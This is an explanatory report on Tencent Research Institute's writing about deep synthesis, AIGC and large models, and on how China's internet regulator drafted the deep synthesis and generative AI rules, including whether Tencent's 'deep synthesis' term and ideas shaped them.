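# Tencent Research Institute's reports on deep synthesis, generative AI and large model governance

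## What is Tencent Research Institute, and how can a company's report reach Chinese regulators?

Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院) is the in-house policy think tank of Tencent, a Shenzhen company that runs the messaging app WeChat and is one of the world's largest video game publishers. Its researchers write on law, policy, economics and society. Since 2020, several of their reports have covered AI-generated images, speech and text, and the safety of the models that produce them.

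In a May 2020 report, Tencent Research Institute proposed the term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) as a replacement for "deepfake". In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, used "deep synthesis" in the title of a binding regulation. Judging whether the report had anything to do with the regulation requires knowing what kind of body the institute is and how the CAC writes its regulations.

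### The institute and its people

The institute's founding date is hard to determine, partly because Tencent has used the English name twice. About eight years after its own founding, Tencent opened an engineering centre called "Tencent Research Institute", with six laboratories for subjects such as data storage and Chinese language processing. The centre has no evident connection with the policy institute, which was operating by 2015, when Si (2015) spoke at a seminar on internet law as the policy institute's secretary-general.

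The speaker, Jason Si (Si Xiao, 司晓), is now the institute's dean. According to the biography in CUHK LAW's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), he holds a doctorate in law and is a Tencent vice president who oversees policy research on the digital economy, online platforms and new technology. He also supervises students at Peking University and sits on the council of the China Law Society.

In 2019 he was dean, general manager of Public Strategy Research and Director of Public Policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* (2019). *Jason Si*, a profile by the online safety organisation FOSI, lists him as vice general legal counsel of the group as well. So the person in charge of the research also held senior posts in Tencent's legal and public policy work. This places the institute close to the people who look after Tencent's interests with the government, though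 it doesn't make the research wrong.

Tencent Research Institute's website groups its work under law and policy, digital society and the industrial economy. The institute also runs special projects, including one on AI and society. Its best-documented author on AI law and ethics is Cao Jianfeng, a lawyer who was a research fellow there from 2015 to 2026 and now teaches at Shenzhen University. He led the planning and writing of more than a dozen industry reports, according to Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*. He also belongs to the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society.

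### "Tech for Good"

Much of the institute's writing on ethics comes under the slogan "Tech for Good" (科技向善), which began as a research project started by Si. Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* dates the project to 2017 and gives the slogan two halves: new technology should benefit as many people as possible, and companies should design their products to prevent misuse. Tencent adopted the phrase as its corporate mission in November 2019, according to the company timeline in Tencent's *Our story*. The institute then linked its AI principles to the slogan in the slides of Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), which say that AI should be "available, reliable, comprehensible, controllable" and that technology for social good is the goal for society as a whole. Tencent also uses the slogan in public relations. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, repeated it at a Shanghai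 AI conference during Beijing's crackdown on large technology companies but avoided mentioning the crackdown, as South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference* reported. Both halves of the slogan matter for reading the reports, since the first is an argument for letting a technology spread and the second implies that somebody must restrain it.

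### Four terms that overlap

A deepfake (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery") is a realistic image, video or recording that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. People make deepfakes with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. The English word comes from the username of a Reddit poster who, in late 2017, put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. Many people in China first encountered the technique in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. The China analyst Matt Sheehan recounts both episodes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024).

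Deep synthesis is a much wider category. Under the 2022 regulation, it covers the use of deep learning and similar algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, whether or not anyone is deceived. The face-swap clip falls under it, and so does Ai Ling, a virtual singer that Tencent launched for Children's Day in 2020. Si (2020) praised Ai Ling in a speech for a voice close to a real person's. Ai Ling is hardly a deepfake, though, because an openly virtual singer does not pass for an existing person.

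AIGC, short for AI-generated content, is the usual term in Chinese industry for what generative AI produces and for the business built on it. If an online shop uses generative AI to write its product descriptions, the descriptions are AIGC, and they are also deep synthesis because the regulation covers text. The two terms don't always both apply. Software that sharpens an old photograph is doing deep synthesis, but few people would call the photograph AI-generated content.

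"Large model" (大模型) is the Chinese policy term for large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. One example is Tencent's own Hunyuan, which the company unveiled in September 2023. When a chatbot running on Hunyuan writes a letter, the letter is AIGC and writing it is deep synthesis. But the face-swap clip of 2019 did not need a large model, and a company can use a large model to sort customer complaints without publishing any synthetic media.

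These overlaps have legal consequences. Sheehan (2023) points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI covered almost the same applications as its deep synthesis regulation from a few months earlier. The regulators had changed the name and the list of concerns more than the technology covered.

### How the CAC makes a rule

The CAC was created in 2014 and is part of both the Chinese Communist Party and the government. Its central task has always been controlling online content. It has limited in-house expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies on outsiders. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has pieced together its rule-making procedure from published texts and conversations with people who advised on the drafts. The steps vary from rule to rule, but for the regulations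 on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis they were roughly as follows.

1. An event outside the bureaucracy creates pressure to act. In August 2019 a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and an argument over privacy and misinformation followed. By November the CAC and two other bodies had issued a first, vague rule on false audio and video. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put deepfakes on its list of matters for legislation, which gave the CAC a mandate for something more thorough.

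2. The CAC consults academics, think tanks and companies. This can mean an informal chat, a workshop or a specially commissioned report. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts. Most give general advice, but the CAC asks some of them to draft passages, and it sometimes sets up a formal drafting group.

3. One of the CAC's bureaus, of which there are more than a dozen, writes the draft. The choice of bureau affects who gets a hearing, because each bureau chief has a network of experts to call on. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted the deep synthesis regulation.

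4. The draft goes to the other bureaus of the CAC and then to the relevant ministries and agencies, all before the public sees a word of it.

5. The CAC publishes a draft, often in its own name alone, and invites comments from experts, companies and ordinary citizens. For deep synthesis it did so on 28 January 2022.

6. The ministries comment on a revised version, and some of them sign the final text alongside the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed the deep synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022.

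Co-signing can change the content of a rule. The draft on recommendation algorithms contained nothing about monopolies. China's competition regulator then became a co-signer, and the final version had a clause against using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for the clause.

### Where a company's report can enter

A report is most likely to influence officials early, while they are still defining and naming the problem. The CAC was openly asking for help at that stage. In early 2019 it assigned an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank under the industry ministry. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies for descriptions of their software for making or detecting deepfakes, and for any recommendations.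 Tencent's institute published its first report on deep synthesis four months later. The timing suggests a connection, but Sheehan does not report one.

The second opening is the expert consultation in step 2. A company's researchers may take part, or an adviser who has read their report may raise its ideas. The institute has advantages here that a lobbyist would lack, because its people mix with the academics and technical experts whom regulators consult. Si wrote about large models in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (2024). Cao spoke on ethics compliance at HKU Law's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023) in Hong Kong.

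The institute's links with CAICT are closer still. The bookseller Porchlight Books has an author page, *Caict*, with a joint note for the institute and CAICT's Internet Law Research Center. A publication edited by CAICT staff also names Cao as a member of a World Internet Conference working group on AI. One of the editors was Lin Shi, very probably the CAICT director of that name who had led the committee on deepfakes. This is good evidence that people at the two organizations know each other, but weak evidence of influence, because people can sit on the same working group for years without changing each other's minds.

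Public comment, at step 5, is the only stage that openly invites companies to respond to a draft. The draft already sets out the title, scope and main duties by then, so comments are better suited to softening a requirement than to replacing the concept behind it. Companies do not regularly take part in the two rounds among ministries, although a ministry could pass on an argument it had heard elsewhere.

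After a rule takes effect, companies and regulators stay in contact through the algorithm registry, a government filing system in which providers of certain public-facing algorithms must describe them and submit a security assessment. At one meeting with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites. A clear report with ready-made definitions, whoever wrote it, would be useful to regulators in that position.

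Still, a company institute competes with think tanks that have much closer ties to the party and state. More than 1,900 think tanks are active in China. In *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), the German research institute MERICS distinguishes "official" think tanks, which are units of the party and state, from "semi-official" ones, which are attached to bodies such as universities. Official think tanks have the most direct effect on policy and the least freedom in their research. Tencent's institute belongs to neither group, so it has to persuade officials from outside the party and state.

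### Why so little of this is visible

Most of the drafting happens in private. The CAC does not always publish the names of its advisers, and informal conversations may leave no record. Outsiders usually have to guess even which bureau wrote a draft, based on which one collects the public comments.

Occasionally, people involved in drafting a regulation reveal where an idea came from. The regulation on recommendation algorithms includes a provision protecting workers whose schedules are set by algorithms, which is an odd subject for an internet content regulator. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the provision came from the public outcry over a September 2020 magazine investigation into the dangers that delivery apps created for their riders.

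Nobody has given comparable testimony about "deep synthesis". Sheehan calls the term's path into the draft a mystery, and offers two possibilities: Tencent's government relations staff may have pressed for it, or it may have drifted into general policy language, where the drafters found it. The published reports and rules allow an outsider to check whether words and ideas match and which came first. In order of date, the main texts are:

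- May 2020: the institute's *AI-Generated Content Development Report 2020: Deep Synthesis's First Year of Commercialization* (the title is in Sheehan's translation)
- 13 July 2020: an article on deep synthesis and China's Civil Code, Tencent Research Institute's *"AI深度合成"首次纳入民法典* (2020)
- 21 January 2022: Tencent's report on explainable AI, which the institute announced in *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022)
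- 28 January 2022: the CAC's draft of the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions), signed on 25 November 2022 and in force from 10 January 2023
- Early 2023: the institute's trend report on AIGC
- 11 April 2023: the CAC's draft measures on generative AI, which became the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), in force from 15 August 2023
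- 2024: the institute's report on the safety and ethics of large models
- 2025: the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force from 1 September

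## Why did Tencent replace "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", and did the rules follow?

### What alarmed regulators in 2019

Before Tencent proposed its new term, Chinese officials were mainly worried about face-swapping. In everyday Chinese, deepfakes are called *huanlian*, "changing faces", according to de Seta's *Huanlian, or changing faces* (2021), and amateurs had been posting them since at least 2018. The maker of a famous face-swapping clip from February 2019 took it down within two days and apologised. By April, a subcommittee of China's legislature had added a ban on forging a person's likeness to the draft Civil Code. According to Sheehan, the subcommittee explained that "some ministries" had raised the problem of face-swapping.

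Zao made the problem bigger that August by letting anyone with a phone swap faces with a celebrity in seconds. In November the CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Radio and Television Administration issued rules for online audio and video. TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) reported that platforms had to mark material made with deep learning or virtual reality more clearly. The rules also banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news. Jamestown Foundation's *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* says officials warned then that deepfakes could endanger national security and disrupt social order. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably rushed these rules out, so a company could reasonably expect stricter ones to follow.

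### The argument of the May 2020 report

The institute published *AI-Generated Content Development Report 2020* six months later. Sheehan's summary is the main account of it in English, and the quotations here are his translations.

The institute objected to the use of "deepfake" for all AI-generated content, which it called "amateur and unscientific" and unfair to the technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. It then described uses in entertainment, education, healthcare and other industries, with the implication that most uses are legitimate, and predicted that commercial ones might take off in 2020. Deep synthesis, it wrote, "won't erode truth in society, and it isn't a threat to world order". Governments should therefore not rush to regulate, and should be tolerant and prudent when they did. (The Chinese phrase is most likely 包容审慎, which the government itself uses for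 its approach to new kinds of business.)

The report did not argue against all regulation. It described the origin of deepfakes in pornography and the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and surveyed American, European and Chinese rules.

Tencent had a commercial interest in the institute's argument. Its games, streaming platforms and film studio could all use synthetic faces and voices. When it launched its AI white paper in July 2020, it also announced an AI entertainment platform, an AI console for broadcasters and a content review platform, according to Tencent (2020). It later sold custom digital humans, and TechSpot's *China's Tencent now offers a $145 deepfake creation service* described that service with the word the institute had tried to retire. Tencent's interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to check each step.

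**Is "deepfake" unscientific?** The institute had a point, because "deep synthesis" names a technique, while "deepfake" usually names a use of it. A film studio and a blackmailer may well use the same software. Sheehan agrees that Chinese policy writers were applying a loaded word to too many uses. Scholars writing in English had a similar need and used "synthetic media", which *All Around Me Are Synthetic Faces* (Whittaker, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020) applied to any photo, audio or video that a machine had generated or manipulated. Even "deepfake" has no settled meaning. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) analysed 826 academic publications and found that definitions differ, including on whether a deepfake must be intended to deceive.

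But Chinese writers have kept the word "deepfake" for discussing deception, where it is still useful. In September 2026 a research institute of the state news agency Xinhua published an article calling deepfakes a major source of risk, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

**Are most uses legitimate?** That depends on what one counts. At the end of 2020 the vast majority of deepfakes were still fake pornography, according to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020). If the count includes every voice assistant and photo filter, harmless uses easily outnumber harmful ones. Replacing "deepfake" with "deep synthesis" therefore makes it almost automatically true that most uses are legitimate, but it doesn't help the women in the pornography. The useful applications were real, though,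 and Tencent was not alone in pointing to them. The neurologist Rees had made the case for them in *Here's how deepfake technology can actually be a good thing* (November 2019).

In May 2020 it was defensible to think the threat to truth was overstated, since a convincing fake video still took considerable skill to make. Later evidence is mixed. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video of Ukraine's president announcing surrender on live Ukrainian television. *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* (张 and 肖, 2025), which recounts the incident, also finds that technical hurdles, social conditions and the precautions of likely targets still limit what deepfakes can do in international politics. A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down the American stock market in May 2023, but CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* rates the lasting damage as nominal.

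The institute's remark about world order has held up better than its remark about truth. Fakes have improved a great deal since then, and in 2025 they improved far more than even many experts had expected, the computer scientist Lyu (2026) writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*. They now reliably fool ordinary people and even some institutions on low-resolution video calls and social media, according to University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous*. Tencent's own platform, WeChat, deleted 532 deepfake items and shut 209 accounts in a crackdown on advertisements that impersonated celebrities, Deng reports in *WeChat targets deepfake celebrity scams in latest crackdown*.

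The conclusion that regulators should be tolerant doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. A fake pornographic film harms the person in it even if the public can still tell what is true, and a rule against such films need not slow down a film studio. Some Chinese scholars reject the order of "commerce first, strict rules later". 詹 and 陈 (2025), in *公共安全视角下深度伪造风险的概念模型与生成机理*, put rapid commercialisation at the start of the process that makes deepfakes a public danger. Their model is conceptual, however, and it fits the early history badly, because deepfake pornography began with a hobbyist on Reddit before there was much of an industry.

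### The July white paper and the Civil Code article

Tencent repeated the case in *腾讯人工智能白皮书*, a general white paper on AI published on 10 July 2020 with a preface by Si. *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020) used an English translation by Jeffrey Ding and Caroline Meinhardt, in which Tencent calls deep synthesis "a highly creative and groundbreaking technology" and asks regulators to "be prudent".

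*Deepfakes for Good*, a summary, lists the examples of beneficial use. Film studios had created doubles of dead actors and matched actors' lips to dubbed dialogue. Online shops let customers see themselves in different outfits. Project Revoice recreated the voices of people who had lost theirs to illnesses such as motor neurone disease. The list also includes Zao, the app that had caused the outcry a year earlier. Including it suggests a loose standard for "legitimate", although the app was a commercial success.

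The governance proposals come at the end. According to the preface and table of contents of Tencent's *腾讯人工智能白皮书* (2020), they were:

- a "multi-level" system of governance, with "agile and flexible" methods. Si's reason was that AI changes quickly and keeps getting more complex;
- laws that take account of international competition and of the technology's economic and social value, with pilot schemes to try things out first;
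- the involvement of several academic disciplines, and international cooperation.

The table of contents puts all three headings on page 39, so the sections under at least the first two must be short. The headings are statements of attitude more than draft rules. For example, a reader could not tell from them who should label a synthetic video.

Three days later, Tencent Research Institute published an article whose title announced that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time. The Code, which the legislature had passed that May, does not contain the term. Article 1019 forbids infringing a person's likeness rights by, among other things, using information technology to forge (伪造) the likeness. The same word for "forge" appears in 深度伪造, the Chinese for deepfake. Lawmakers had banned a harmful act, but the institute's headline presented this as the law's first recognition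 of a technology and replaced the lawmakers' word with the institute's own term.

### What the rules took and what they added

The official text of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), has 25 articles. The table lists each main point beside its nearest earlier source and follows a rough English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022).

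| Matter | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Nearest earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Deep synthesis" throughout | The institute's May 2020 report |
| Scope | Text, speech, music, faces and bodies, other images, virtual scenes (Article 23) | The same report; in part, the 2019 audiovisual rules |
| Consent | Providers prompt users to notify anyone whose face or voice they edit, and to get that person's separate consent (Article 14) | The Civil Code; the law on personal information |
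| Labels | An unobtrusive mark on all output (Article 16); a prominent label where the public might be misled (Article 17) | The 2019 audiovisual rules |
| Content review | Providers check what users put in and what comes out (Article 10) | The CAC's long-standing controls on online content |
| Security assessment | Required for tools that edit faces or voices or might affect national security or image (Article 15), and for new products that could sway public opinion (Article 20) | A CAC document of 2018 on assessing internet services |
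| Registry | Providers able to sway opinion or mobilise people file their algorithms, as do their technical suppliers (Article 19) | The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms |

Only the rules' name and scope come from Tencent. The duties mostly extend what the CAC was already doing, and Sheehan does not trace any of them to the institute. He finds other possible origins for the registry. A Chinese law professor called for one in 2016, and an expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's public list of the algorithms its agencies use.

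The rules' tone is somewhat closer to what the institute wanted. The CAC said it aimed to support healthy business growth as well as reduce risk, according to China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*. Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write their own standards, which fits the white paper's "multi-level" governance. Article 22 sets no new fines and refers to penalties in existing law.

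But the Provisions took effect across mainland China on a single day, without a pilot scheme, and they contain political duties that no company would have asked for. Providers must keep to the "correct political direction" (Article 4), and they may not offer publishing functions to users whose real identity they have not verified (Article 9). The CAC already had a habit of issuing a quick rule and replacing it when it proved inadequate, so little of the rules' agility can be credited to the white paper.

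### A broadcaster and an actor's face

Suppose a television station streams a drama on its own app. The lead actor is unavailable for the last two episodes, so the station uses a software company's model to put the actor's face on a stand-in and imitate the actor's voice.

The Provisions apply because the station is using deep synthesis to provide an internet service (Article 2). On a plain reading, the station is the "provider" and the software company is a "technical supporter". If the station had instead made the scenes with the software company's public online tool, the station would be a "user" and most of the duties below would fall on the software company.

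The actor must be told and must give separate consent. A signature on an ordinary acting contract probably isn't enough, since separate consent means agreeing to this particular use. Article 14 only requires suppliers of the editing tool to prompt its users about consent. Other laws require them to obtain it, including the Civil Code, which protects a person's voice in much the same way as their face. If the training recordings contain the actor's personal information, the rules on personal data also apply to those recordings.

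Calling the result a "virtual human" does not help either. In *虚拟数字人系列之六*, the law firm partner 段志超 and two co-authors classed a digital human modelled on a real person's appearance as face replacement under the draft (段, 徐 and 王, 2022).

The model edits faces and voices, so the station and the software company must carry out a security assessment before using it, or hire a specialist to do so. The station must then review the material that goes into the model and the scenes that come out.

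Every synthetic scene needs the unobtrusive mark. The scenes very likely need a visible label too, since Article 17 lists both face replacement and voice imitation, and viewers would otherwise take the performance for the actor's own. The text requires only that the label be in a "reasonable" position, so a station could argue for a caption at the start of the episode rather than one that stays on screen. The 2025 labelling rules also address this. Nobody may remove either mark.

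The station must file its algorithm if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which is debatable for a drama. If the station used the same model to make the actor's double read invented news, it would break Article 6's ban on fake news, however it labelled the result. Article 24 also requires the station to follow the broadcasting authority's rules.

The case is harder if the actor is dead, as some in Tencent's examples are. Article 14 doesn't specify who should consent on a dead actor's behalf. By 2024 Chinese companies were selling digital "resurrections" of dead relatives, and Conventus Law's *Deep Synthesis Not Deepfake* treats their legality as an open question.

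A rule aimed only at deepfakes might not have applied to the station if the actor had agreed and the audience knew. The wider term means that even honest uses require paperwork.

### Did the report change the rule?

Sheehan's evidence is mostly about timing. The term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. It became somewhat more common in policy discussion over the next year and a half, and in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The word "deepfake" does not appear in the regulation, only in an accompanying article, which explains that the rule responds to the Central Committee's call for action on deepfakes.

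The party's leadership still used "deepfakes" in that December 2020 call, seven months after the report. The new term therefore replaced it during 2021 or very early in 2022, when the CAC was consulting outside experts. This timing is consistent with an adviser or a company having introduced the term, but doesn't prove it. In his summary, Sheehan describes technology companies as "successfully nudging regulators" towards the new term, but in the body of his paper he treats how it reached them as unknown, which the evidence better supports.

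The CAC's drafters may instead have put the term together themselves. 段 and colleagues note that earlier CAC rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, already dealt in general terms with "generation and synthesis" algorithms and with deep learning. The drafters could easily have combined the two into "deep synthesis", and the definition in the Provisions uses both phrases. But the recommendation rules date from 2021, after the report, so Tencent may have influenced their wording too.

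The drafters also had a practical reason to avoid "deepfake". They were writing duties for lawful businesses, and it would be odd to require a company to register as a provider of forgery services. Foreign usage may also have influenced them, since Chinese policy writers follow English-language debates closely and "synthetic media" was already in use. These explanations are compatible, and a regulator who needed a neutral word might well have adopted the one Tencent had proposed.

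It is less clear where the rules' scope came from than where their name did. Chinese regulators had been concerned mostly with face-swapping, but the institute described a much larger field to show how useful the technology was. The CAC then regulated that larger field, including computer-written text and photo enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired on Tencent by contributing to a broader, though somewhat milder, rule. He also allows that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway. The 2019 rules support this, because they already covered audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality in general. The CAC also had a record of extending its remit, and a wide definition gave it more to supervise.

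The Provisions' coverage of text is the main thing that the 2019 audiovisual rules cannot account for. Text generation soon mattered more than face-swapping. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Provisions were signed, and their wording on text generation already covered it.

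## What did the AIGC trend report propose, and how does it compare with the 2023 generative AI measures?

Tencent Research Institute held a forum on AIGC on 9 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, and published its *AIGC Development Trend Report* on 31 January. The full report is hard to obtain. *AI-Generated-Content Tools to Be Next Rage, Tencent Says* (Liao, 2023), a short summary for the business news service Yicai, covers industries, costs and forecasts but no governance proposals. The best source for those is the forum, which Pekingnology translated into English in *The Future of AIGC & ChatGPT*.

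The moderator, Jian Yang, was a Tencent vice president and the institute's chief consultant. Two of the six guests worked for Tencent. The other four came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the state think tank CAICT. Their views aren't Tencent's official position, although the institute published them.

### What AIGC is, and where it would spread

Nobody at the forum gave a formal definition of AIGC. Jun Yin of Tencent Games said that the term broadly means any use of AI to generate content, and narrowly means the development of large language models. Yuntao Wang of CAICT divided the field by type of output into text, audio, images and video, and virtual spaces.

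Wang, from the state think tank CAICT, gave examples at Tencent's forum that are nearly the same as those in Article 23 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect the next day. Both lists include text style conversion, question-and-answer dialogue, face replacement, posture manipulation and 3D reconstruction. Wang was probably following the regulation, though CAICT may have helped to write the regulation's list.

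The institute's choice of industries also repeated, at least in part, what CAICT, a state think tank, had published four months earlier. In September 2022, CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书* (2022) covered the use of AIGC in media, online shopping and film. A passage translated by CSIS adds entertainment and gives the reason that these industries are already highly digital and need a lot of content. Wang named the same four industries and gave the same reason at the forum. Liao's summary of the institute's report also gives this reason, using e-commerce, media and entertainment as examples.

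Wang gave the example of news software that had cut the time it took to generate an in-depth report from 30 seconds to under two seconds. Online shops were using virtual presenters and letting customers try products on virtually, and film companies had used AI to restore the 1937 film *Street Angel*. Wang thought the technology was still at an exploratory stage in medicine and manufacturing.

Yin said all this happened in 2022 because of large open datasets, better hardware, and theoretical advances such as diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Yin and Xin Yao, a computer scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, both doubted that the results amounted to a new kind of intelligence.

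### The risks and the proposals

Yao said that much of the data developers collect from the internet is wrong. A model trained on it produces new errors, which end up in the next model's training data, and some may become permanent. Of the risks discussed, this is the most relevant to the later rules. Baoyuan Wu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, was also concerned about plausible but false answers, as well as copyright and the difficulty of tracing who is responsible for a piece of content. Weiwen Duan, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed bias in the data. Nobody raised the environmental impact of training large models.

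The guests' proposals were mostly general:

- **To developers:** consider safety throughout the building and training of a model, instead of checking the output afterwards (Yao).
- **To regulators, managers, scholars and industry together:** build a "predictable governance model" that leaves protected space for innovation (Duan).
- **To specialists outside engineering:** help define the problems early, because engineers may not foresee the indirect harms (Wu).
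- **To the research community:** don't let ethical worries push everyone into defensive work. Researchers who study how to make deepfakes have to declare the risks, while those who study detection don't, and Wu thought this was discouraging useful work on attacks.
- **To schools and universities:** decide what to teach students who can get a chatbot to write their thesis (Yao).

Yao added that society does not need to solve these problems before promoting the technology. Yang wanted a balance between legal limits and room to develop. None of them proposed a licence, a label or a rule on liability, so the forum gave regulators very little wording they could use. The CAICT white paper had already offered separate advice to government, industry, companies and society.

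### How the forecasts have held up

According to Liao, the trend report forecast that AI would generate 10 to 30 percent of picture content within five years, in a market worth 60 billion yuan (about $8.9 billion). The report took these figures from 6pen Art, a Chinese AI image generator whose business clearly stood to benefit from a high forecast. Liao also quotes a foreign consultancy's forecast that the whole AIGC market would reach $110 billion by 2030.

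The first deadline is early 2028, so neither forecast has failed. Both forecasts are also loosely worded. The share of pictures depends on whether one counts every phone snapshot or only published images, and the size of the market depends on whether it includes chatbots and coding tools.

The report's broader expectation of rapid growth was right. By October 2025 the state-run China Internet Network Information Center was on its second yearly report on the use of generative AI, *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), and the government was promoting the wide use of large models. Some of the forum's other judgements held up less well. Wang expected the metaverse to be the main testing ground, but people took up chatbots instead. Shuming Shi of Tencent AI Lab said that a few American institutions were doing the vast majority of the work, but by the summer of 2025 the law firm Linklaters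 was citing DeepSeek as the leading example of a maturing Chinese industry.

The report also predicted that AIGC would greatly reduce the cost of making content. In April 2023, for example, Tencent's cloud division began selling custom digital humans for about 1,000 yuan ($145), according to TechSpot. The customer supplied three minutes of video and 100 spoken sentences, and the digital human was ready in about a day. Because the product copies a real person's face and voice, it is subject to the Deep Synthesis Provisions' requirements for separate consent and visible labels. The low price makes the consent rule more important, since it is easy to find three minutes of video of someone else.

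### The April draft and the July text

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, ten weeks after the trend report. Abroad, Italy had suspended ChatGPT on 31 March, as PwC's April 2023 briefing noted. The CAC and six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and education, issued the final Interim Measures in July. The table sets out the main differences.

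| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China (Article 2) | Services to that public; an express exemption for research and use not offered to it (Article 2) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
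| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" (Article 4) | The same (Article 4) |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and within three months retrain the model so that it does not recur (Article 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Article 14) |
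| Labels | As in the Deep Synthesis Provisions (Article 16) | The same (Article 12) |
| Security assessment and registry | Every provider, before launch (Article 6) | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where existing law sets no penalty (Article 20) | No new fines (Article 21) |

The final text clearly does not apply to a start-up that is still testing a homework chatbot for secondary-school pupils in its own office. The draft was less clear because it mentioned development as well as use, so a cautious lawyer might have told the company to comply from the first day of training.

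The engineers train the model on millions of web pages, some of which give the wrong date for a battle. The draft would have required the company to guarantee that its data were accurate, which nobody who trains on the open internet can honestly do. The final text requires it to show that it took reasonable steps, such as filtering and sampling. The rules for answers changed in the same way. If the chatbot gave a pupil the wrong date, the company would have broken the draft's requirement of true and accurate content, but under the final text compliance depends on what the company did to reduce such errors.

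The draft would have required the company to undergo a CAC security assessment before launch in every case. Under the final text, the company can argue that it doesn't need one because a homework helper cannot sway public opinion. That argument is weaker if pupils can ask the chatbot about anything.

If a pupil then gets the chatbot to write something politically forbidden, both versions hold the company responsible as if it had produced the text itself. The final version removes the three-month deadline for retraining but requires the company to report the incident. The company must also label the chatbot's output where the Deep Synthesis Provisions require it, and protect what pupils type in. The final version requires it to prevent minors from becoming dependent on the service, whereas the draft applied this to users in general.

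So the CAC relaxed its requirements on truthfulness and paperwork, but hardly at all on political control. National standards issued in April 2025 follow the same pattern. They are "recommended" standards, which are not compulsory in themselves under Chinese law, but they guide the official testing and filing of models. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (CSET's English text, 2026) requires developers to reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. For accuracy in general, it requires only that developers use technical measures to reduce errors.

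Serious inaccuracy is on the list of 31 risks, but the threshold is high. The example in the companion standard on data annotation is an answer that gives step-by-step advice on building a perpetual motion machine. The standard on training data excludes inaccuracy from its 5 percent test and calls for a separate, unquantified assessment of whether the data are truthful. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

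### Did Tencent soften the text?

Three of the changes match views that the forum's guests or the institute had expressed. The exemption for research puts Duan's "protected space" into law. Yao's account of bad data explains why a guarantee of accuracy was unworkable. Article 3 of the final text provides for "tolerant and prudent" (包容审慎) supervision, a phrase absent from the draft that fits what the institute had asked for in 2020.

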